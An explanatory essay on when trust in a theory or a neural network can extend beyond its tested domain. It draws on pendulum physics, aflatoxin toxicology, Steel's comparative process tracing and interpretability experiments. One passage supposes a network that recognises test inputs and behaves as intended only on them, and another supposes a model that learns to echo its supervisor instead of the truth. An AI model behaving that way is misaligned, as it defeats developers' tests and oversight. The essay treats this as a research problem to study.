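# Trusting scientific theories beyond their tested domain as an analogy for trusting AI models

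## The question, and what in a neural network corresponds to a theory

Scientists and engineers rely on theories in cases where nobody has tested them. Geologists date rocks billions of years old from decay rates that physicists have measured for little more than a century, and engineers calculate the loads on bridges that have not been built. They can usually justify this with more than the theory's record of success, such as a known mechanism or the number of separate facts the theory explains. The same kind of trust is harder to justify for neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence (AI), because people use them on inputs where nobody has tested them and often have little except their record to go on.

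The textbook formula for a pendulum's period, the time of one full swing back and forth, is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula does not include the width of the swing. Suppose a student tests it at swings of up to 10° from the vertical. At 10° the true period is about 0.2% longer than the formula's value, too little to notice with an ordinary stopwatch, so the formula passes. At 90°, with the string horizontal at release, the true period is 18% longer. In between, the excess is 0.4% at 15°, 1.7% at 30° and 7.3% at 60° (Gatland, 2007, *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*).

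The student's measurements don't show this. A better clock would reveal the 0.2% excess, but the student would still have to guess how the excess grows with the size of the swing. A straight line through zero and that one point gives an excess of under 2% for a 90° swing, a parabola gives about 15%, and other curves could give any value.

The mechanics behind the formula removes the guesswork. The force that pulls the weight back is proportional to the sine of the angle, and the derivation of the formula replaces the sine with the angle itself, in radians. At 10° the two differ by half a percent. At 90° the angle is 57% larger than its sine. So anyone who knows the derivation knows where the formula must fail and in which direction: the real force is weaker than the assumed one, and the real pendulum is slower. They can also work out by how much. Starting from the conservation of energy,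 Gatland writes the true period as a series,

T/T₀ = 1 + (1/4)x² + (9/64)x⁴ + …, with x = sin(θ₀/2),

where T₀ is the formula's value and θ₀ the angle of release. Cutting the series short gives a value that is always too low, and a small adjustment to the last term gives one that is always too high. With only three terms, the two limits at 90° are 1.160 and 1.195. The exact ratio, 1.180, lies between them, and nobody had to time a wide swing to find that out.

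The *tested domain* of a theory or model is the range of conditions or inputs in which people have checked it against known answers, here swings of up to 10°. *Extrapolation* is relying on it outside that range. A student who trusts the formula at 90° because it has never failed is extrapolating from its record. The student would do better to compute the period at 90° from the conservation of energy. This is *theory-backed extrapolation*, which relies on an account of why the formula works. It still requires many assumptions, for instance that the same forces act on a wide swing as on a narrow one. The difficulty of knowing this without already knowing the untested case is called the extrapolator's circle. But physicists have tested those assumptions on falling weights and planets as well as on pendulums.

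### What a test score covers

A neural network's output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, describes the usual training procedure. Developers collect inputs paired with correct outputs and set some of the pairs aside. An algorithm repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs on the remaining pairs are from the correct ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. The developers then test the finished network on the pairs they set aside. Because the network was not trained on these pairs, its score on them is evidence of how it will do on further examples of the same sort, meaning that the training, test and future examples are all independent random draws from a single probability distribution.

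While that holds, the test is very informative. If a network gets 200 of 10,000 test inputs wrong, its measured error is 2%, and its true error on that distribution is very probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. Nickel (2024) points out in *No free delivery service* that even this is an inference and not a measurement. But developers who draw their test set at random from the inputs they care about can justify the inference without any further assumption about the network or the world.

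Inputs that differ systematically from those a network was trained and tested on are *out-of-distribution*. The network's error on them equals its error on the old distribution plus a remainder, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the "price of changing distributions". The test score puts no limit on that remainder. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) shows when the ordinary guarantee fails. If every kind of input in the new distribution was at least a tenth as common in the old one, the error can grow at most tenfold, for example from 0.1% to 1%. If the new distribution contains inputs that never occurred in the old one, no such factor exists, so the guarantee doesn't limit the error.

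People use "out-of-distribution" loosely for any circumstances that the data did not cover well. According to *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026), they then use the term to explain both a network's failures and its successes in those circumstances. The term explains neither, and for a chatbot nobody could even write down the distribution it refers to.

Many current test sets are also not random samples. Their makers collect what people happened to publish or rate, so a few popular items appear very often and most almost never do. To work out what such a set can establish, Nickel considers every "possible world", meaning every set of unseen answers that fits both the data and the stated assumptions. The test is valid if the measured error is close to the true error in nearly all of these worlds. For film recommendations and factual questions, Nickel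 proves that with few assumptions the test is invalid for the vast majority of the domain, and that collecting more data in the same way is far too inefficient to fix this. The proof depends on a demanding standard that counts every possible question equally, including the countless ones nobody will ask. That standard seems about right for developers who care about rare and new questions, but those who care mainly about popular ones are better off than the theorem suggests.

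### Rules that agree on every tested input

Aaronson and colleagues give a small example of how a network could score perfectly on its test data and fail completely elsewhere. A network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and by accident the top-left pixel is red in every training and test photo. One rule that fits is to answer by the animal. Another is to answer by the animal if the pixel is red and give the opposite answer otherwise. The two rules agree on every photo in the collection but disagree whenever the pixel is not red. Nobody seriously expects a real network to adopt the second rule, but the theorems of the 1980s, which explain why learning works within one distribution, don't explain why it would adopt the first. That explanation has to come from the network's *inductive bias*, the kind of rule a learning system tends to adopt when several fit its data.

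A better test on the same data will not help. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves this for systems that change over time. If two systems produce identical observations in the baseline domain and differ only in deployment, any statistical test is equally likely to give a particular verdict on either one. The feature that changes could be as harmless as a pixel, or it could be whether the input comes from a test. A network that recognised test inputs and behaved as intended only on those would pass every test its developers gave it.

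The pixel example is a modern version of a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Goodman invented the word "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines it, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations equally support predicting that the first emerald examined after the date will be green and predicting that it will be blue. The date in its definition doesn't prove that "grue" is the contrived word, because in a language whose basic words are "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", the definition of "green" needs a date. Goodman concluded that no feature of logical form separates the good word from the bad one. He instead preferred "green" because it is more entrenched,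 meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. It is unclear what entrenchment would mean for a network, although one trained on human text has arguably inherited some of this habit.

Philosophers of science call the wider problem *underdetermination*, the failure of evidence to settle which of several theories to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill. Suppose someone spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The same problem arises for neural networks, because a large enough network can approximate practically any function. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, concludes that if you add any prediction you like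 to the data, some setting of the weights will reproduce both. The network's own confidence doesn't solve the problem, because Scorzato reports that the usual confidence scores tend to be more inflated the further an input lies from the training data.

The *no-free-lunch theorem* makes this precise by counting the functions that fit the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, with arithmetic that wraps around after 18. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious rule, f(x) = x, sends 0 to 0. The rule f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) also fits, because the added product is zero at all three points, but it sends 0 to 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to any given number.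 In general, with k possible answers, the functions that fit the data divide equally among those answers at every unseen input, so a learner that treats all functions alike does no better than chance there.

Belonging to a small family, the 361 straight lines, does not favor f(x) = x, because the other rule also belongs to a family of 361, formed by fixing its leading terms and varying the rest. By that family's standard, the straight line is the exception. Ebtekar and colleagues then argue that experience cannot justify the preference either. Even if a bias has worked on past problems, the next problem is still an unseen input one level up, and the same count applies to it.

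The no-free-lunch theorems are less worrying than their reputation suggests if Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) are right. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, they argue that averaging over all functions equally amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible, and that nobody has to grant that assumption. They defend the weaker claim that for every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. A learner therefore needs a bias, and that bias has to be justified by something other than the data.

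The same is true of scientists. Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries, as Scorzato notes, before physicists found that they do not always hold. Theories and networks both go beyond their data, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not distinguish them. But the physicist in the pendulum case has a linking assumption that can be stated and checked separately. Aaronson and colleagues offer one candidate for networks. They prove that if a learned rule depends on only a few features of the input and was fitted to enough examples, it will carry over to a new distribution that matches the old one on the relevant features, however much the two differ elsewhere. The relevant features include both those that the true rule uses and those that the learned rule uses. If the learned rule also depends on the corner pixel, the guarantee no longer holds once the corner changes colour. Applying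 the theorem therefore requires knowing what the learned rule depends on, which the test score does not show.

This gap is tolerable in many present uses because somebody looks at the photo and notices the mistake. But developers also want to use networks for *uncheckable tasks*, whose answers no human can reliably judge at the time, such as forecasting a drug's effects over thirty years or reviewing the safety of a system too complicated for any reviewer to follow. One proposal for training models towards such tasks is *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which developers train a more capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor, hoping that it will do better than its labels. The problem is the same as with the cat photos. The rules "give the true answer" and "give the answer the supervisor would give" agree wherever the supervisor is right, but they give different answers where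 the supervisor is wrong, and on an uncheckable task nobody can reliably tell when that happens.

### The network as formula, as stopwatch or as pendulum

Arguments about trusting neural networks the way scientists trust theories often shift between different comparisons. In the pendulum example, the network could correspond to the formula, the stopwatch or the pendulum itself, and each comparison requires different knowledge.

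If the network is like the formula, it is a *theory* and its outputs are the predictions. Scorzato compares networks with traditional scientific models in this way and finds much the same sources of error in both: faulty measurements, a model that misdescribes the phenomenon, and badly fitted parameters. They differ only in degree, but the difference is large, because networks are far more flexible and have vastly more parameters. On this comparison, trusting a network beyond its tested domain requires knowing that the rule it has learned is at least roughly the rule that holds there. Matching outputs do not establish that. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a correct explanation of how the network computes its outputs does not establish it either, because a model can match a phenomenon's outputs perfectly, and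 the explanation can describe the model perfectly, while the phenomenon works in some other way. The student with the pendulum had a derivation as well as a formula, but a network provides only the formula, so knowledge of the phenomenon's structure has to come from elsewhere: the choice of data, constraints built into the network, or independent theory about the subject.

The stopwatch suggests a different standard. People trust an instrument without treating it as a description of anything. A telescope's maker can read an inscription on a distant tower through it, walk over to check, and then point it at the moon, because the optics of the lenses are the same for both. Duede divides instruments into those that work through a physical process, like a mercury thermometer, and those that work through a procedure with a theory behind it, like a computer simulation. In both cases, trust rests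 on more than a run of good readings. For example, users of the thermometer know it has a limit at about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, without having collected bad readings below it. Duede argues that neither basis for trust applies to networks, because scientists do not have the same relation to the process that produces the output. His argument depends on networks being opaque, which could change with further research. He also rejects the comparison with a human expert, but holds that reliance on networks can be justified in some new way. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, attributes the difference to calibration. A classical instrument has a fixed, physically grounded link between what it registers and what it reports, whereas training data help to set that link in a learned one, so two trained systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. To trust a network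 as an instrument, people would need to know that the link holds under the new conditions, and why.

In another comparison, the network corresponds to the pendulum: it is the *phenomenon*, and the theory belongs to the people who study it. The theory might describe the steps by which this particular network turns inputs into outputs, or how training in general favours some rules over others. Someone would need to know that the theory is true of the network, including for inputs they have not yet tried. Researchers have an advantage over most other scientists because they can read every weight, repeat any run exactly, and change one part to see what follows.

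But a theory of the network predicts what the network will output, which may not be true. Someone who had discovered the corner-pixel rule could confidently predict that the network will call the next yellow-cornered cat a dog. Trusting the network's answers requires a further argument that the process the theory describes leads to right answers. Sometimes that argument is easy. The method of addition children learn at school, carrying digits from column to column, is provably correct for numbers of any length. If researchers could show that a network uses this method, they could trust its sums as long as it keeps to the method. No such guarantee is available for a thirty-year drug forecast, and a complete account of the network's steps would not establish whether those steps match what drugs do in the body.

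## How knowing a mechanism lets scientists extrapolate

Toxicologists who suspect that a substance causes cancer cannot test it by feeding it to people, so they feed it to rats. To justify extending a result from the tested case (rats) to the untested one (people), scientists usually appeal to the *mechanism*, the parts and steps that produce the result.

The simplest approach, *simple induction*, doesn't require knowing a mechanism. Researchers assume that a result carries over to the untested case unless they have a specific reason to doubt it. The philosopher Daniel Steel criticizes this rule in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. The main objection, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, is that the rule permits more extrapolation the less one knows. A researcher who has never compared rat livers with human ones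 may extrapolate from rats to humans, while a colleague who has found twenty differences may not. The rule also doesn't specify what to do about a known difference, although any two species differ in many ways.

Relying on simple induction can be dangerous. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe the drug benoxaprofen, which worked in trials on patients aged 18 to 65 but killed a significant number of elderly patients once doctors prescribed it routinely. They add that nobody follows simple induction without limits. For example, nobody thinks that a drug's effects in plants always carry over to people. Even supporters of simple induction therefore have to judge whether two cases are similar enough, and they need a basis for that judgment.

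### The extrapolator's circle and Steel's way out

The toxicologists might justify the extrapolation by saying that the same mechanism operates in rats and people. But this leads to a dilemma, which Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. If they don't know how the substance acts in people, they cannot say that it acts as it does in rats, and the extrapolation is unjustified. If they do know, they already know whether it causes cancer in people and had no need of the rats. They also cannot treat the rat result as a hypothesis and test it on people, since they used rats because they could not run that test.

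Steel answers that partial knowledge of the untested case can be enough. In *comparative process tracing*, researchers work out the mechanism in the tested case stage by stage. They then compare the two cases only at the stages where the cases are likely to differ in ways that would change the result. Experience with related organisms helps them choose these stages. In cancer research, metabolism is an obvious stage to compare because it varies between species and often determines whether a substance causes cancer.

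Researchers can save further work by focusing on the late stages of the process. Suppose a cause acts through the stages A → B → C → D, and every influence on the outcome passes through D. If changes in A affect D in the untested case as they do in the tested one, differences at B and C don't matter, because a difference that blocked the effect would show up at D. Researchers can then compare D alone, even if they can't observe B and C in the untested case.

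Steel supports the method with a theorem. The version that Russo (2009) gives in *Comparative process tracing* applies to a substance that causes cancer in rats and has no pathway in rats that lowers the risk. Such a substance also causes cancer in humans if and only if the mechanism is intact in at least some humans. The theorem does not establish how many people are at risk or how large the risk is.

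Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, considers comparative process tracing the best analysis of extrapolation so far. But he sees it as a more detailed form of argument by analogy and suggests that some extrapolations may not need it. Extrapolation from clinical trials may be an example. Russo notes that people usually apply a trial's result to the wider population without comparing mechanisms. The benoxaprofen deaths show the risk of doing so.

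### The aflatoxin case

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on crops in warm, humid regions. It causes liver cancer in rats but seems harmless in mice. Eaton, Williams and Coulombe (2025), in *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*, report that a standard laboratory strain of mice developed no tumours even on a diet with 150,000 parts per billion of the toxin, whereas 8 parts per billion gave tumours to 70% of rainbow trout. Simple induction therefore predicts that the toxin is dangerous to people if it starts from rats, and safe if it starts from mice. People who had eaten more of the toxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. A controlled trial on people would have been unethical.

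Aflatoxin does no damage until the liver converts it. In phase I, liver enzymes oxidize the toxin and turn some of it into a highly reactive compound called an epoxide, which attaches to guanine, one of the four bases of DNA. The damaged DNA can then mutate and start a tumour. In phase II, other enzymes can make the epoxide harmless by binding it to a small molecule called glutathione before it reaches the DNA.

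Mice seem to owe their safety to phase II rather than phase I. In one comparison of liver extracts, mouse liver made the epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat liver and about five times as fast as human liver, so a toxicologist who looked only at phase I would have expected mice to be the most vulnerable of the three. In phase II, the mouse enzymes were about 50 times as active against the epoxide as the rat enzymes, and the human enzymes had little or no measurable activity. At a later stage, the liver DNA of exposed mice had only 1.2% as much toxin bound to it as that of exposed rats. Researchers also found that the toxin caused the same type of mutation in human cells in a dish as in living rats. People resembled rats at the stage that seemed to protect mice, and Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide.

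Rats and mice differ in thousands of ways, so the contrast in phase II could have been a coincidence. Researchers tested this by breeding mice without the gene for the protective enzyme. According to Eaton and colleagues, these mice had 112 times as many toxin molecules attached to their DNA as ordinary mice. This is much better evidence for the mechanism than a comparison between species, because the two groups of mice differed mainly in that one gene.

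Even so, the account was incomplete. Gerdemann, Cramer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, gave the toxin to whole liver cells instead of extracts. Rat and mouse cells bound the epoxide to glutathione at similar rates, and human cells did not bind it. The mouse cells also quickly turned much of the toxin into a less poisonous product in phase I, and they seemed to repair damaged DNA faster. Phase II therefore only partly explains why mice are safe. The conclusion about people still held, because it depended mainly on the human liver's lack of protection, not on exactly how mice are protected.

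Researchers could learn from rats that aflatoxin is dangerous to people, but not how dangerous it is. Steel reported more toxin bound to DNA in humans than in rats, which would mean that aflatoxin affects people at least as much as it affects rats. Trott objects that this compares human cells in a dish with cells in living rats. Gerdemann and colleagues found the most DNA damage in rat cells and no detectable damage in human cells, although their human cells came from frozen stock and processed the toxin slowly. The risk also varies between people, because about half lack the gene for the only human liver enzyme with significant activity against the epoxide. In one experiment, cells from people with the gene had only a third as much damage as cells from people without it.

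### Checking a theory's assumptions

Scientists often want to extrapolate a theory rather than a single experimental result. A well-known principle in economics, associated with Milton Friedman, is to judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Mayer (1999), in *The domain of hypotheses and the realism of assumptions*, argues that this principle needs a qualification, because people often have to apply a theory to cases where its predictions are untested. Mayer's criterion for these cases is whether the theory's assumptions hold as well as they did in the cases where it passed its tests.

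The assumptions only have to be nearly true. The pendulum formula's assumption about the sine is never exactly right, but it is close for the narrow swings in the student's tests and far off at 90°, so by Mayer's criterion the wide swing lies outside the formula's domain. The example also shows how the criterion can avoid the extrapolator's circle, because scientists can often check an assumption in a new case without knowing the outcome there.

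The criterion covers only assumptions that somebody has thought of. The better calculation, which uses conservation of energy, also assumes that the weight stays at a fixed distance from the pivot. For a weight on a string, this is true for release angles up to 90°. If the student releases the weight from any higher, the string goes slack and the weight falls, so the calculation gives the wrong period even though energy is still conserved. The calculation would have been right for a rigid rod. A student who had listed only the assumptions about gravity and energy would have found that both held and trusted the result.

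### When the mechanism is incomplete or its surroundings change

Howick and colleagues raise a similar worry about medicine, where they think mechanisms rarely justify extrapolation. In one of their examples, doctors believed that extra heartbeats put heart attack survivors at risk of sudden death. Certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. But in a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking one of two such drugs died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat within ten months, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo. The drugs had also set off a harmful process that nobody suspected.

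Steel could reply that researchers don't need to know every process, only the late stages through which every influence has to pass. But the suppression of extra heartbeats must have looked like such a stage, and the harm bypassed it. The example is weaker against Steel in another respect, because his method starts from an effect researchers have observed in the tested case, such as tumours in rats, whereas the argument for the heart drugs rested on reasoning about the mechanism. If doctors had first seen the drugs save lives in one group of patients, an unknown harmful process would have threatened the extrapolation less, though that process could still have been stronger in the next group.

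Researchers also tend to discover mechanisms in laboratories, where they exclude as much interference as possible. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. But in a clinical study it did not lower patients' levels of certain steroids, presumably because the body compensated.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright explains such failures in general terms using the idea of a *nomological machine*, an arrangement of parts stable enough to give regular outputs for given inputs. She holds that we find regularities only where such an arrangement is in place and nothing interferes with it. One of her examples is a toaster, which browns bread reliably on a kitchen counter but would not under water. On this view, knowing how the parts work justifies extrapolation only if we also know that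 the arrangement is present in the new case and shielded from interference.

Cartwright's main example, as Howick and colleagues retell it, is a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India. It gave young children and their mothers extra food, health care and advice, and severe malnutrition among children under two fell by at least 33%. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Children's bodies presumably use food in the same way in both places, but families in Bangladesh often replaced their usual meals with the extra food or gave it to other members. The programme there also advised mothers, but men did the shopping and, in many households, the mother-in-law ran the women's side of the home.

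A defender of mechanisms can count the household as part of the mechanism, which makes "the child eats the food" a late stage that somebody could have checked in Bangladesh before the programme began. That seems right, but the planners would have had to think of checking it, and no one has a complete list of the surroundings a mechanism depends on. Howick and colleagues add that a plan to bypass husbands and mothers-in-law could have made them resentful and even abusive, which would have harmed the people the plan was meant to help.

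Sometimes an intervention destroys the mechanism that scientists relied on to predict its effects. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone benefited. But two crops required fast harvesting, so landowners began to rent combine harvesters instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, and gave up the feasts, bonuses and lenient tenancies they had used to secure labour. Even someone who understood the village economy perfectly before the project could have wrongly predicted how it would work afterwards.

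Howick and colleagues also doubt that mechanisms always behave regularly, because some epilepsy drugs can cause seizures and some antidepressants can make depression worse. One could reply that an unknown factor explains these exceptions. Howick and colleagues answer that this assumes a deterministic world, but extrapolation doesn't require determinism. If a drug helps nine patients in ten and harms the tenth purely by chance, doctors can still extrapolate that proportion as long as it is stable. In practice, they often don't know whether it is.

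### Whether the circle is really broken

According to Howick and colleagues, comparative process tracing does not escape the circle even in Steel's own example. Steel cites research that included human material to establish that both phase I and phase II are similar in rats and people. They argue that this human evidence makes the rats redundant. But they also object that some of it came from laboratory work on human samples, not from patients, and this objection undermines their argument. Human samples can show that the toxin damages human DNA but not that such damage leads to tumours in a living body, which researchers learned from the rats.

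Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, suggests judging such disputes by asking how much the conclusion, or one's confidence in it, would change if the result in the tested case had been different. The less it would change, the more redundant the tested case is. If rats with the same DNA damage had stayed free of tumours, the case against aflatoxin would have been much weaker, so the rats were not redundant. Reiss (2019), in *Against external validity*, argues that asking whether a study carries over encourages poor reasoning, and would instead reason directly about the untested case. The rats would then be one of several pieces of evidence about people.

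A more serious limit is that the aflatoxin case was unusually easy. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that people had already eaten the toxin and developed liver cancer, so researchers only had to find out whether one had caused the other. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that nobody has yet tried in the place they care about. Suppose free insecticide-treated bed nets have reduced malaria in one region. The nets only work if people hang them up properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing instead. In a region where nobody has handed out nets, existing statistics can't show what people would do with them, because that stage of the mechanism has never operated there. Researchers could hand out nets to find out, but that would be the test the extrapolation was supposed to replace.

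Khosrowi thinks researchers can still make some progress. They can test some parts of the mechanism separately, for instance by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes, and they can ask residents what they would do with a net. People may misjudge their own behaviour or give the answer that gets them a free net, so this evidence needs cross-checking. It may show that the nets are likely to help, but rarely by how much.

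Howick and colleagues themselves accept extrapolation from mechanisms where the knowledge is good enough. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan can distinguish the two. Knowledge of the mechanism should also have raised concern about giving benoxaprofen to frail elderly people, because the liver breaks down the drug and their livers are weaker. In both examples, the mechanism shows where a result does *not* carry over. This is easier than showing where one does, because a single important difference is enough to rule out an extrapolation, while justifying one requires confidence that no such difference has been missed.

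Extrapolating from a mechanism requires the conditions below. For a neural network, the tested cases are the inputs on which people have checked its answers, the untested cases are all other inputs, and the mechanism is the computation inside the network, which researchers have begun to interpret.

- Researchers have observed the result itself in the tested case and have not merely inferred it from the mechanism.
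- They have confirmed the mechanism by changing a part of it and getting the effect they predicted, as with the mice that lacked the protective gene.
- They have good grounds for thinking they know where the two cases could differ in ways that matter, and they have compared them there.
- No other process bypasses the stages they compared or works against them.
- The surroundings on which the mechanism depends are also present in the untested case, and relying on the mechanism there does not alter it.
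- They can make the comparison without already knowing the answer in the untested case.
- The conclusion is no more precise than the comparison allows. Similar mechanisms may justify a claim that an effect exists, but a claim about its size also requires that each stage has a similar strength in both cases.

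## Predicting untested behaviour from a network's internal mechanisms

AI researchers can observe every step of a neural network's computation on any input they choose, whereas toxicologists could not watch aflatoxin act in a living person's liver. *Interpretability* is the study of what a network computes internally. If researchers can identify the mechanism behind a network's answers, that knowledge might justify trusting the network on untested inputs, much as knowledge of metabolism justified extrapolating from rats to people.

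### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one of the best-understood networks to do only addition modulo 113. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 112 + 3 gives 2. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training, and the researchers tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it got nearly all of them right too.

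The network is a small *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models. By studying its weights, the researchers found that it represents each number as a rotation and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly a weighted sum of five terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where a and b are the inputs and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single term would barely separate the right answer from the best wrong one, which scores 0.998. But a wrong answer that does well on one term does worse on others, so the sum gives the right answer a clear lead.

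The researchers confirmed this by intervening, as the biologists did with the mice. When they removed the five terms from the network's scores, the network did no better than chance. When they removed everything else, it did slightly better than before. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method of addition in a different type of network, also supported by interventions.

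Someone who knew this mechanism could have trusted the network on the remaining 70% of pairs without testing them. In practice nobody needed to, because testing them all was easy. Knowing the mechanism does not justify trusting the network beyond those pairs. The network has one input symbol for each number from 0 to 112, so it cannot take 113 as an input, and a clock with 114 hours would require a new network. The analysis does not easily carry over to other tasks either. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, partly because some of them have no similarly neat algorithm to look for.

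The account is also incomplete. The five terms explain 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and about 15% of the neurons in its main layer don't closely fit the description. The exhaustive test shows that the unexplained parts do no harm here, but nobody would know whether they did harm in a domain too large to test exhaustively.

Knowing the mechanism let the researchers see that the network was already building the general method when, judging by its test score, it seemed to have only memorised the training pairs. From about 1,400 passes onward, removing the five terms hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more, although its performance on the other pairs didn't improve until thousands of passes later. But the researchers knew which terms to remove only because they had studied the finished network, and they had no way to predict when the improvement would come.

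### Checking the mechanism on each new input

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether knowledge of a mechanism can predict which answers will be right on unfamiliar inputs. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and gave it five tasks:

- **Names.** The model reads that Alice and Bob were working at a shop and that Bob decided to give someone a pen. It has to output the name that appears only once.
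- **Prices.** The model has to say whether the price of an item lies between two limits.
- **Countries.** The model has to name the country a city is in.
- **Exams.** The model answers multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.
- **Refusal.** The model has instructions to pretend that it knows nothing about Harry Potter. It then sees a passage from one of the books and has to avoid revealing where the passage comes from.

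Earlier research had worked out the mechanism for names and prices, but only parts of the mechanism for each of the other tasks. For the exam questions, for example, researchers knew little more than how the model handles the multiple-choice format.

Huang and colleagues then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol or the wording of the question, and the model made more mistakes. On the name task, its accuracy fell from 98% to 71% when they reworded the prompt.

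Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the model still uses the known mechanism on a new input. In the name task, the mechanism has an intermediate step that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method works as follows:

1. On familiar prompts that the model gets right, the researchers look for the part of its internal activity that carries this record. They test a candidate by copying it from one prompt to another and seeing whether the answer changes as the mechanism predicts.
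2. They give the model a new prompt, for example one with Chinese names, and save both its answer and that part of its activity.
3. They copy the saved activity into the model while it processes a familiar prompt, say about Carol and Dan. If the model chose the first name in the new prompt, it should now answer "Carol".
4. They repeat this with many familiar prompts. The more reliably the expected answer appears, the more likely they take the original answer to be right.

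Nobody needs to know the right answer to the new prompt. If the model reached its answer another way, the copied activity will probably contain no clear record, and the familiar prompts will give mixed results.

A less demanding method, *value probing*, trains a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read the record ("first" or "second") from the same part of the network's activity. If the classifier cannot read the record clearly on a new prompt, the researchers predict that the model's answer is wrong.

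They compared these methods with two that require no knowledge of the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. The other is an ordinary probe, a classifier that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using internal activity at the last token of the prompt, a conventional place to look. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The table shows results for each method's best setting.

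| Task | Inputs | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | familiar | 98% | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Names | Chinese names | 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Prices | familiar | 96% | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| Prices | another currency | 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Countries | familiar | 90% | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 | 0.603 |
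| Countries | Japanese template | 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| Exams | familiar | 65% | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Exams | misleading extra option | 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Refusal | familiar | 97% | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |
| Refusal | longer passages | 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| Refusal | reworded question | 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

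On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe often matched or beat counterfactual simulation. Outside the tested domain it usually did much worse, and on reworded name prompts it scored 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten out-of-distribution test sets and averaged about 14% higher than earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent.

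In another experiment on the country task, the researchers varied the size of the change by starting each prompt with two example cities from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and counterfactual simulation and the model's confidence predicted its errors about equally well (0.932 and 0.933). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the score for confidence dropped to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

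This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism helps outside the tested domain, but the experiment favoured the method. The researchers chose changes that left the correct way of solving each task the same, and they knew every right answer. The advantage was also small on the exam questions, where they knew least about the mechanism.

The method also checks only whether the mechanism is operating, which doesn't guarantee a right answer. If a model had learned a false fact about a city, the mechanism would presumably still operate normally and produce a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues found some early steps that strongly influenced the answer but hardly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model completes those steps easily even when it goes wrong later. This fits Steel's advice to compare mechanisms at their late stages.

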